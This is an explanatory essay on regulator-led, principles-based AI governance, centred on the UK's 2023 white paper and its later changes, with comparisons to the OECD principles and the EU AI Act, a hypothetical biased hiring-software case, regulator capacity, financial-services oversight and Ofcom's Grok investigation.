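# Principles-based, regulator-led AI governance and its adoption across countries

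## What regulator-led AI governance is and how policies move between countries

Regulator-led AI governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through a country's existing regulators. The government publishes a short list of general principles, such as safety and fairness, and the bodies that supervise banking, medicines or personal data apply them in their own fields. The United Kingdom set out the best-known version in a 2023 white paper. The main alternative is a horizontal AI law, a single statute that sets duties for AI across all sectors. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024.

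The model has four parts. Its foundation is a set of common principles, which follow an approach called principles-based regulation: rules state an outcome and leave the means open. For example, a rule might require a lender's credit decisions to be fair without listing the variables its scoring software may not use. Existing regulators then put the principles into practice. The argument for using them is that a medicines regulator, for example, already knows how medical devices fail and has inspectors and legal powers.

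Regulators working separately may interpret "fairness" differently, though, and an insurer that handles health data may answer to several of them at once. So the approach also needs a central team in government, which Britain calls the "central functions", to monitor risks, look for gaps and coordinate the regulators. The last part is a state institute that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. It is usually called an AI safety institute, although several now have other names. The institute does technical work and leaves enforcement to the regulators. A country can adopt any one of these parts without the rest.

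### Whether a rule binds, and who enforces it

Whether an AI rule is binding, so that breaking it has legal consequences, is a separate question from who enforces it, as the table shows. Debates about AI policy often confuse the two. They can seem linked because sector regulators apply the non-binding British principles, while the European Act is binding and has a new central office.

| | Sector regulators apply it | A central body applies it |
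|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | US agencies using existing statutes on AI in their fields; any AI law that names sector regulators as its enforcers | The EU AI Act, where enforcement falls to the European Commission and its AI Office |
| Non-binding guidance | The United Kingdom's 2023 principles | The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency |

People tend to overlook the top-left cell. A parliament could turn a list of principles into legal duties and leave the medicines regulator in charge of medical AI. A smaller step would be to give regulators a "duty to have regard", which obliges them to consider the principles when they use their powers. National institutions share enforcement of the EU Act with the Commission and the AI Office, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight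 jurisdictions. Where a member state gives its share to an existing regulator, the Act belongs on both sides of the top row.

A statute does not always bring penalties. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, relies on guidance, information requests and public disclosure. Non-binding principles, meanwhile, usually operate alongside older, binding law. A British lender whose software discriminates by race breaks equality law whatever the status of the AI principles, so much depends on what the older law covers. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that comparisons should cover all of a country's policy instruments, because its best-known document can hide both strengths and gaps. They also distinguish legal force from implementation. A voluntary code may explain good practice in more detail than a statute does but carry no penalty, and a statute may create a duty that nobody has the budget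 to enforce.

### The OECD principles

Much of the shared vocabulary of these policies comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. An expert group of more than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions and universities did the preparatory work in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. In May 2019 all 36 countries then in the OECD adopted the Recommendation, together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania (AIhub, *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). A month later G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from the same text.

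There are five principles:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy named as part of this;
- transparency and explainability;
- robustness, security and safety;
- accountability.

The principles are more demanding than their headings suggest. Transparency, for instance, includes giving people harmed by an AI system enough information to challenge its output. In November 2023 the OECD rewrote the text's definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers systems that generate text and images. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, on uses outside a system's intended purpose, and on the means to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves dangerously.

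An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to meet, but it is not legally binding. The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a commentary on the 2024 revision, presents this as an advantage because each country can fit the principles to its own conditions and pace. The commentary counts 47 adherents, including the European Union.

In the second half of the recommendation, the OECD asks governments to adopt "outcome-based approaches" and to review and adapt their existing regulatory frameworks. This broadly resembles the regulator-led model but does not commit governments to it. The European Union adheres to the same principles and uses the OECD's definitions in its legislation, so a government's signature is weak evidence of which model it will choose. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* cites more than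 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles, in over 70 jurisdictions, as of May 2023. Governments reported those initiatives themselves, and the total does not show how many would have existed without the principles.

### Providers, deployers and models that belong to no sector

The OECD addresses its principles to "AI actors", which covers everyone with an active role in a system's life, from design to retirement. Regulators usually need to distinguish between the provider, which develops an AI system or model, and the deployer, which uses it in its own activity. If a company builds software to rank emergency patients by urgency and a hospital uses it, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The company can cause harm by building a poor tool, and the hospital can cause harm by using a good tool on patients it was never meant for. Under the EU AI Act, the provider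 of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, provide for human oversight and monitor its performance after sale.

Sector regulators can handle that case reasonably well because the software has a single purpose that falls under a regulator. General-purpose AI models are harder for them because each model can do many different tasks and other firms build products on it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, use the older label "foundation models" for pre-trained systems of this kind. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of current capability.

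Suppose one such model runs a bank's customer service, drafts a hospital's clinical notes and tutors pupils in a school. Its provider may hold no licence in banking, health or education. Each regulator can question the bank, hospital or school it oversees, but none of these deployers can inspect the training data or change the model, and a single flaw will probably reach the regulators as three unrelated complaints. Some dangers, such as a model helping a criminal to write malicious software, do not clearly fall within any sector regulator's remit. Software agents, which are models that act through other programs, widen this gap in oversight. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that an agent can complete several steps and alter an outside system before any person reviews the result.

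The EU places duties directly on the provider of a general-purpose model, who must document it and inform the firms that build on it, with further duties if the model poses systemic risk. In the regulator-led approach, the central team and the testing institute have to oversee these models. They can learn a good deal about a frontier model, but nobody can compel its provider to act on their findings unless a legislature grants that power.

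### How policies travel

The United Kingdom promoted parts of its approach abroad, and other governments have had to decide what to take from it. Political scientists have studied such borrowing, which they call policy transfer, for decades. Dolowitz and Marsh (2000), in *Learning from abroad*, define it as a process in which knowledge about policies, administrative arrangements, institutions or ideas in one political setting is used to develop them in another. The definition is deliberately wide enough to include both a minister who picks up an idea at a conference and a drafter who copies a statute.

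A related literature studies policy diffusion by looking for patterns across many countries. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of liberal economic and political reforms, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) write that diffusion occurs when earlier choices abroad systematically affect a government's own decisions. The rival hypothesis is that each government decides independently, in which case two countries facing the same technology may write similar rules without either considering what the other has done. Most researchers now group the ways policies diffuse into four mechanisms, and Gilardi (2012) gives examples of each in *Transnational diffusion*.

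Policies spread through learning when governments use the experience of others to estimate what a policy would do at home. When Italy banned smoking in bars and restaurants, the ban took hold more easily than expected. Swiss advocates of a ban found the example persuasive because Italy had a reputation for lax enforcement, and a canton bordering Italy was the first in Switzerland to adopt its own ban.

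**Competition.** Governments copy rivals' policies to avoid losing trade or investment. For example, developing countries are more likely to sign bilateral investment treaties, which give foreign investors legal protection, when their direct competitors have signed them. A country that exports coffee to Europe responds to treaties signed by other coffee exporters to Europe, but not to those signed by countries that sell steel to North America.

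**Coercion** occurs when a powerful state or organisation attaches conditions to something others want. Countries in Central and Eastern Europe, for example, had to adopt the EU's existing body of law to join. Gilardi would prefer to reserve "diffusion" for influence between equals, but he keeps coercion in the list because so much of the literature does.

**Emulation** occurs when governments adopt a policy because it has become the proper thing for a state to have, largely regardless of its effects. Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, found that need did not explain which countries created national science-policy bodies. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had taught governments that a modern state coordinates its science. For example, Congo set up a national research council in 1963, when it reported having nine research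 scientists.

These mechanisms are difficult to tell apart in practice. A government that accepts a lender's conditions may also believe the lender's economics. Gilardi notes that different scholars have used much the same figure, the share of countries that already have a policy, to measure emulation and to measure learning. So a count of adopters is weak evidence of why they adopted the policy, and it may not even be evidence of diffusion. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, examined the public lists in which governments disclose their own uses of AI. They found no significant convergence in what the lists record and warn that any similarity could simply reflect common administrative problems.

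Better evidence comes from direct traces, such as a borrowed template or a record of technical assistance. For example, Venezuela copied Mexico's blacklist of tax havens so literally that its law referred to the Mexican constitution and listed Venezuela itself, which Mexico had blacklisted.

How much a policy varies between countries also depends on whether they adopt a principle or a model. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whose work Gilardi draws on, defines a principle as a general direction that leaves many designs open, and a model as one complete design. Latin American governments adopted Chile's private pension system, a model, without major changes, while the reforms inspired by the principle of universal health coverage varied widely. By this reasoning, the OECD principles should produce very different national arrangements, while testing institutes should be more alike across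 countries because each is a specific organisation with a specific job.

EU rules also spread abroad through the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung, building on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work, divide it in two. In the *de facto* effect, companies offer EU-compliant products outside the EU because maintaining a second version costs more than it saves. In the *de jure* effect, other governments adopt EU-like rules. They may do so because they think the rules are good (learning), because their exporters already comply (competition), or because the EU makes trade terms depend on it (coercion). Writing in 2022, before the AI Act was final, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to produce both effects.

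The British approach spreads mainly when governments choose it. It has no close equivalent of the *de facto* effect, because a firm will not redesign a product worldwide to satisfy a non-binding principle that each regulator interprets for itself.

### Copying the form and acquiring the capacity

Congo's research council raises a problem that all such choices share. A government can quickly copy an institution's form and still lack the ability to do what the original does. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, call this isomorphic mimicry. An organisation adopts structures that work elsewhere, and those structures hide how little it does. The mimicry lasts when outsiders reward it, for example when donors pay for a modern-looking agency without checking its results. A second danger, which they call premature load bearing, arises when governments and donors give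 the new body overly complex tasks too early.

A country can adopt a policy in good faith and still fail to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite research on International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified them, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Many of the others lacked the money to implement the treaties.

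Pritchett and colleagues wrote about poor countries and development aid, so their argument does not fully apply to countries such as Canada or Japan. They accept that some solutions, such as vaccines, transfer well, but they are sceptical about transferring work that depends on many discretionary judgements. Parts of AI governance may transfer as vaccines do. A published test for whether a model will help with a cyberattack should work much the same in Nairobi as in London, given access to the model and people who can run the test. But deciding whether a particular bank's use of AI is fair requires discretion, and the regulator-led model consists largely of such decisions.

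The model costs little in a country whose regulators are already competent, because building that competence is the expensive part. A government cannot import it from abroad. A government whose data-protection authority has a handful of staff and no technical unit can publish the same principles as the United Kingdom and assign them to that authority, but the authority will still lack the staff and expertise to do the added work.

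## The United Kingdom's design: five principles applied by existing regulators

The United Kingdom had an advantage in capacity because it already had experienced regulators for medicines, finance, competition and personal data. In March 2023 its Conservative government proposed that they regulate AI as well, in a white paper (a formal statement of policy) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is still the basic text of the British model, although later ministers have changed what they ask regulators to do with it.

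A hypothetical case shows how the design works and what its limits are. A supermarket chain receives 20,000 applications for store jobs and buys software to shortlist them from a small vendor, which built it on a large AI developer's general-purpose model. The software gives lower scores to people with gaps in their work history, so it rejects a disproportionate number of women who took time off to raise children. None of the three companies intended this, and the women receive only a standard rejection email. DSIT explained its proposals with a similar case about a fictional firm called Good AI Recruitment Limited.

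### A description of AI in place of a definition

DSIT described AI by two characteristics that make it difficult to regulate, adaptivity and autonomy. Adaptive systems learn patterns from data and may draw inferences in ways their programmers did not foresee, which makes their reasoning hard to explain. Autonomous systems make some decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible. DSIT did not write a legal definition of AI. It pointed out that experts have not agreed on one, and argued that rigid wording would soon be out of date.

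The CV tool has both. Nobody wrote a rule against career breaks, and the software rejects people before a recruiter reads their applications. A filter that discards everyone without a driving licence follows a rule that somebody wrote, so it would fall outside the description even if it were just as unfair.

Such a loose description is workable because the white paper created no fines, so no penalty depends on whether a product counts as AI. Regulators could write narrower definitions for their own fields, and the government promised to step in if those definitions diverged too much.

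DSIT also declined to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. It argued that software that looks for superficial scratches on machinery is fairly low-risk, even in a power station, and that a chatbot for a clothes shop needs less oversight than a similar one that helps to diagnose patients. Regulators were to judge each use in its context and consider what would be lost by not using AI as well as the danger of using it. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lists recruitment software as a high-risk use.

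### The five principles

The white paper set out five principles. For the supermarket, following them might look like this:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably throughout its life, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks. The supermarket would test the tool again after each update.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and how the system reaches its decisions, in as much detail as the risk warrants. Applicants would learn that software scores their CVs.
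- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes. The supermarket would compare the tool's rejection rates for men and women.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for the system at each stage. The contract with the vendor would settle who checks for bias.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. A rejected applicant could ask for a person to look again.

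DSIT based its five principles on the OECD's but arranged them differently. The right to challenge a decision, which the OECD treats as part of transparency, is a separate principle in the UK list. DSIT did not give human rights and privacy their own principles, but expected regulators to protect them under fairness by applying existing human rights and data protection laws.

Regulators were to work out what each principle meant in their field and publish guidance, jointly where their remits overlapped. For recruitment, DSIT imagined joint guidance from three bodies: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and an inspectorate for employment agencies. It also acknowledged that principles can conflict. For instance, the supermarket needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the CV tool disadvantages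 ethnic minorities, but this is sensitive information it might otherwise avoid collecting. The white paper left regulators to settle such conflicts using their own judgement.

Although the last principle is contestability and redress, DSIT stated that its approach would create no new rights or routes to redress at that stage. A rejected applicant could therefore challenge the decision only where existing law allowed it.

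### The central functions

A 2022 policy paper had proposed only limited central coordination of the regulators. More than 130 organisations and individuals responded, and many wanted more coordination. Businesses complained of a patchwork of rules, and DSIT accepted that some regulators had little access to AI expertise.

The white paper therefore gave the central functions seven jobs. They would monitor whether the framework was working, help regulators apply the principles consistently, and keep a register of AI risks across the economy. They would also support innovators, educate businesses and the public, watch for new developments, and keep British rules compatible with those of other countries. Support for innovators included regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision and with adjusted rules.

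Looking for gaps in regulation is probably the most important part of this work. Regulators of legal services, for example, oversee only six specific activities, so software that drafts wills can escape their oversight altogether. Road safety law has relied on licensing human drivers, which does not help when software drives the car. The central team could propose changing a regulator's remit in such cases, but it could not order a regulator to act, because DSIT wanted the regulators to stay independent.

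Britain already had a body for part of this task, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority and Ofcom, the communications regulator. DSIT praised the forum but noted that it was not created to run a national AI framework. The department decided to place the central functions inside government at first, with a possible move to an independent body later. The EHRC, the most important regulator for discrimination in hiring, is not a member of the DRCF.

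### The postponed duty and the case against legislating

Some regulators told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles. DSIT proposed a duty to have due regard to them, which it expected to introduce after a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows". Regulators would have had to show that they had taken account of each principle, but they could still have decided that their field needed no action. The duty would not have changed companies' obligations. DSIT said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed that regulators were applying the principles well without it. In late 2026, regulators still apply them without a duty.

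Ministers gave several reasons for not legislating. They feared that new duties would hold back innovation and fall hardest on small firms, which make up almost 90% of British AI businesses. They expected detailed rules to become outdated as the technology changed, and thought a new AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators. They also wanted more evidence first, citing a review by Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, that warned against regulating too early.

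The argument about evidence is reasonable, but it depends on the monitoring. Harm like that caused by the CV tool is hard to detect because the people it rejects do not know why. A government that waits for complaints may receive few and wrongly conclude that there is little harm.

DSIT also argued that little is lost by starting without targeted laws, because the British Parliament can pass them when needed. This holds only if governments bring such laws forward. The history of the promised AI bill, described below, suggests that doing so is harder than DSIT assumed in the white paper.

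### Who answers for an unfair rejection

The principles do not bind any of the companies in the example, so a rejected applicant has to rely on older law. That law applies less strongly to companies further along the supply chain.

| | Data protection law (the ICO) | Equality law (the EHRC and employment tribunals) | Rules for employment agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket | Covers its use of applicants' data and its automated decisions | Covers how it chooses whom to hire | Do not apply, because it hires for itself |
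| Vendor | Covers its handling of CVs, with lighter duties if it only follows the supermarket's instructions | Applies if it acts as a recruiter or knowingly helps an employer to discriminate | Apply if it finds workers for employers, but probably not if it only licenses software |
| Model developer | Covers personal data used in training | Doubtful | Do not apply |

The employer is the easiest party to hold responsible. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that applies to everyone can still be unlawful if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. The applicant does not have to prove intent to discriminate, but she must bring a claim to an employment tribunal, and a single rejection email gives her almost no evidence to support it.

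The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, has drafted a bill to amend the Act. The bill would extend the section on job applicants to "jobseekers", including people whom an employer identifies or targets with advertisements. Software can harm older workers before anyone has applied by never showing them a vacancy. The bill would also add decisions by AI systems to the section that makes employers liable for what their staff and agents do.

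Data protection law gives the applicant another route. Employers used to be able to leave significant decisions entirely to software only in limited circumstances, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that restriction, as Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026) reported. Employers may now automate hiring decisions if they have a valid reason and suitable safeguards, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The safeguards include telling applicants about the decision, letting them contest it and having a person review it.

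Employers may not realise that they owe these safeguards. The ICO spoke to some 30 employers about automated hiring for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. The main finding, quoted in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, is that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making decisions with no meaningful human involvement. The ICO published draft guidance at the same time. The government also has voluntary guidance on AI in recruitment, and a minister cited it that month, along with existing law, in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Recruitment* (2026).

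A vendor that runs the screening itself and sends the supermarket a shortlist is acting as a recruiter, and equality law applies to it directly. If the vendor only licenses software and does not know about the bias, a claim against it is much harder. The ICO has audited companies that make recruitment tools and used the findings in a 2024 report, but the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment* describes those audits as consensual.

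The model developer is furthest from the applicant. In February 2026, regulators described their powers to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, for its inquiry *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). William Malcolm of the ICO said the regulator's remit covers personal data anywhere in the AI supply chain, from model training onward. That helps someone whose data a developer took without a lawful basis, but the rejected applicant has a different complaint. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said the Equality Act applies to employers and service providers. A developer that sells access to a general model and never deals with applicants does not fit easily into either group. The Human Rights Act does not help the applicant either, because it binds only public bodies.

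Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, took a broader view three weeks later in another session of the inquiry, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Narayan said that existing laws, including the Equality Act, also bind AI developers. That may be right for a developer that sells a hiring product under its own name, but it is much less certain for the developer in the example.

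Neither the EHRC nor the ICO can approve or block an AI product before its launch. No regulator has a clear power to make the developer test its model for bias in hiring, or correct it when customers' results are unfair. A tribunal can compensate one applicant and prompt one supermarket to change its software, but the vendor's other customers go on using the same tool. DSIT foresaw this difficulty in 2023, when it wrote that large language models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit.

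It nevertheless left legal responsibility where it was, on the grounds that too much liability for developers would hamper innovation and too much for businesses that use AI would discourage them from adopting it. Under the existing law, most of the responsibility falls on the employer. Developers can also use their contracts to shift liability towards their customers, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' final report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concluded that they have far too much freedom to do so.

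### The 2024 response

The government narrowed this gap in February 2024, when it replied to comments on the white paper. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) kept the five principles and the existing regulators. DSIT reported that it had begun recruiting the central team, and it issued guidance to regulators on applying the principles. It also asked some of them to publish their strategic approach to AI by 30 April 2024.

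The response included £10 million to build regulators' technical skills, out of a package of more than £100 million. Nine research centres received £80 million of it. Divided equally among the 19 regulators that ministers later wrote to about AI, the £10 million for skills comes to only about £530,000 each. The DRCF's members meanwhile launched a trial advice service, the AI and Digital Hub, for companies whose products cross several remits. The vendor in the example could have asked it about data protection, but the hub's regulators do not enforce the Equality Act.

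In a bigger change, DSIT set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies that build "highly capable general-purpose AI", in effect frontier models. In 2023 it had called specific action on foundation models premature. DSIT accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, because such models are hard to govern under a system that regulates by context. But it set no date and promised to legislate only "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

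Such duties might not have helped the rejected applicant. DSIT wanted developers to make powerful models sufficiently safe, but a model could meet that requirement and still score applicants lower for career breaks. The duties would not have applied if a vendor had built its tool on a smaller model.

### From controlling risk to promoting growth

Labour won the general election of July 2024 and promised a law for the developers of the most powerful AI models. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, however, was a list of 50 measures for using AI to raise economic growth. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Government commits to fund regulators to enable AI growth*, the plan offered regulators money to build their AI skills and encouraged them to set up sandboxes. In return, all regulators would report every year on how they had enabled AI-driven growth.

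The government accepted most of the recommendations in full and promised to set out its approach to AI regulation. Handley Gill, a consultancy that gave written evidence to Parliament, pointed out that neither the plan nor the government's response mentioned human rights.

On 28 January 2026 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Peter Kyle, the business secretary, acted on the plan by sending a request to 19 regulators. The government published the list of recipients with Kendall and Kyle (2026), *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*. It included the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the medicines regulator and the schools inspectorate, but not Ofcom. Ministers chose regulators in the sectors where they thought AI had the most potential, so the EHRC, which enforces equality law in the CV example, received no request.

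In their template letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) asked regulators for a plan by May 2026. Among other steps, they asked regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI, make their approval processes suitable for products that change after approval, and create sandboxes where uncertainty was holding firms back. Regulators were also to report annually, with "transparent metrics", on how they had enabled innovation and growth. Kendall and Kyle argued that people will adopt AI only if they trust its safety, but they did not mention the five principles or ask for equivalent metrics on complaints or harm. A regulator that follows these instructions will therefore measure growth more carefully than unfairness.

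The emphasis changed more than the direction. The 2023 white paper had "pro-innovation" in its title and growth as its first objective, but it also included a register of risks and a promise to look for regulatory gaps. By 2026 the requests to regulators were mostly about adoption. On the day of the letters, Kendall described AI as the engine of economic and hard power and spoke of a race for the future (*Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, 2026).

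Regulators had already begun to adapt. The ICO (2026) sent the government an update on its growth commitments in early February, a year after making them. Bank of England deputy governors Breeden and Woods (2026) replied on 1 April that safe AI innovation had been a focus of their work for several years. It is harder to tell what regulators have delivered. Ministers counted three-quarters of the plan's 50 items as complete by January 2026, but MLex's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan three-quarters complete, tech minister says* (2026) said it was unclear whether these included any items for regulators.

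The government had talked since 2024 of legislating for the most powerful AI models, but by September 2026 it still had not introduced the promised bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and given the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. The government's tone moved back towards safety. In October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to legislate "wherever necessary". On 30 November Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and warned of systems that could improve themselves without human control (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

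Prime Minister Burnham still offered no AI bill and indicated that countries should agree on common principles first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) found no timetable for domestic legislation. Ten days earlier, the government had again stressed the role of existing regulators in its reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

New powers over developers may come through a different law. Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If it passes, the government will not need a developer's permission to do so. But the bill is about cyber security, and Burnham conceded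 that it does not fully deal with the wider problems of AI, such as a model that marks down women for time spent raising children.

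## How the British model has performed, and the pressure to legislate

Britain regulated finance by broad principles before it took that approach to AI. From 2001 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and brokers under eleven short principles, one of which required firms to treat their customers fairly. The FSA also had many detailed rules, but in 2007 it announced it would rely more on the principles and let managers work out how to meet them. The principles had legal force, so the FSA could fine a firm for breaching one even if the firm had broken no detailed rule. No regulator can do this with the AI principles of 2023.

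The approach did not survive the financial crisis in that form. In September 2007 depositors queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that depended heavily on short-term borrowing, and the government nationalised it five months later. The FSA's internal auditors found that supervisors had allowed three years between full assessments of the bank and had not set a programme for reducing its risks. In March 2009 Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

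Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, described the underlying weakness in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), before the worst of the crisis. Black argued that principles can build trust between a regulator and firms, but work only where that trust already exists. A firm has to believe that the regulator will accept an honest interpretation, and the regulator has to believe that the firm is trying to achieve the rule's purpose. Enforcement is also difficult, because firms ignore a principle that nobody enforces but start asking for detailed rules again if the regulator punishes every misjudgement.

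Black returned to the subject in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (2010), after the crisis had destroyed much of that trust. Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013, but one of its successors, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), kept the principles and in 2023 added a twelfth, on good outcomes for retail customers. Supervision changed more. Supervisors began to question managers' judgements instead of relying on them, and since 2016 a "senior managers" regime has made named executives answerable for particular parts of a bank's business. If AI regulation follows the same pattern, the wording of the five principles will matter less than the regulators' ability to find out what companies are doing.

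### What the regulators have to work with

That ability varies a great deal. Three regulators described their resources in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) of 4 February. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said it had around 100 technology experts, and about 60 in AI and machine learning. Mary-Ann Stephenson of the EHRC said its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal functions. She put the resulting real-terms cut at 35% over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future needs with them before its spending review, but it never did so with the EHRC.

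Stephenson thought the commission had fairly strong powers over discrimination but lacked the capacity to use them. It had recently supported an Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software, which was worse at recognising black faces, failed to recognise him. He could not have afforded the case alone, and he had no obvious place to complain other than a court. With its budget frozen, the commission can help only a few people in that position.

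The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the ICO new powers to compel witnesses and to require a company to pay for an outside technical report on its systems, which would let the ICO examine how a developer tested a model for bias. William Malcolm of the ICO told the committee that its existing powers were sufficient where personal data was at stake. There is no simple count of AI enforcement cases, partly because regulators bring them under data protection, equality or online safety law, like any other case.

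Some uses of AI receive much less scrutiny than others. Stephenson called healthcare well regulated and social security less so. The tax authority, for example, tried to identify parents who had left the country but still claimed child benefit. Stephenson said that in 63% of the cases the parents had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home through Ireland, and the data did not record their return across the land border.

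Critics had expected such gaps from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) that large parts of the economy, including recruitment, had no regulator or only partial coverage. It wanted the government to give regulators a statutory duty to consider the principles. Roberts and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), were more sympathetic to the design and thought sector regulators could produce rules well suited to their fields. Their main worry was political, as they expected the government's growing emphasis on innovation, and its willingness to weaken checks in pursuit of it, to undermine the regulators' work. In their letters of January 2026, ministers asked regulators for metrics on growth and none on harm, which is consistent with that prediction.

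The central team in government was supposed to find the gaps. A House of Commons committee asked for an analysis of them in 2023, and its final report in 2024 welcomed the government's decision to carry one out, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. On 25 February 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). Narayan had not seen any single study of the gaps on AI. The government had found one gap, in online safety, and acted on it, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department's field had reviewed theirs.

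Three years after the white paper, nobody in government had a complete picture of where existing law fell short. This is more damaging to the model than the lack of any one power, because the case for waiting to legislate depended on monitoring those gaps.

### Financial services: existing rules and a warning from Parliament

Finance ought to be one of the model's successes, because its regulators are experienced and license the firms they oversee. More than 75% of those firms now use AI, according to evidence reported in Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA and the Bank of England have mostly relied on existing rules. David Geale, an FCA executive director, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that individuals were "on the hook" under those rules for harm that AI caused to consumers, according to The Stack's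 *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services*. The senior managers regime, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, is central to that argument.

In a January 2026 report, the committee accused the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury of a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Firms complained to the committee that unclear rules were having a "chilling effect" on their more advanced uses of AI.

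For example, a manager responsible for a bank's lending software must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but the software may run on another company's model, which that company updates several times a year and does not let the bank inspect. The existing rules don't explain how much testing is enough. A cautious bank may decide not to use the software, and a careless one may do very little testing and hope the regulator accepts it.

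The Treasury Committee made three recommendations, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*. The FCA should publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI and what it expects of senior managers. The FCA and the Bank's regulatory arm should run stress tests that simulate a market shock involving AI. The Treasury should designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties", a legal status that puts important suppliers to the financial system under financial regulators' direct oversight. The committee wanted the guidance by the end of 2026, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*.

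The committee published the replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Bank and the FCA both agreed to take steps. Computer Weekly reported that Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, thought the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent", but she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury" over critical third parties.

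Hillier's complaint is about the delay in using a power that already exists. Parliament has given financial regulators power over AI developers, at least those on which the financial system depends. New legislation would not have prevented the delay, although a law with a fixed deadline might have.

### Grok and the limits of the Online Safety Act

Ofcom's most prominent AI case concerns Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026). Ofcom welcomed the change but kept the investigation open.

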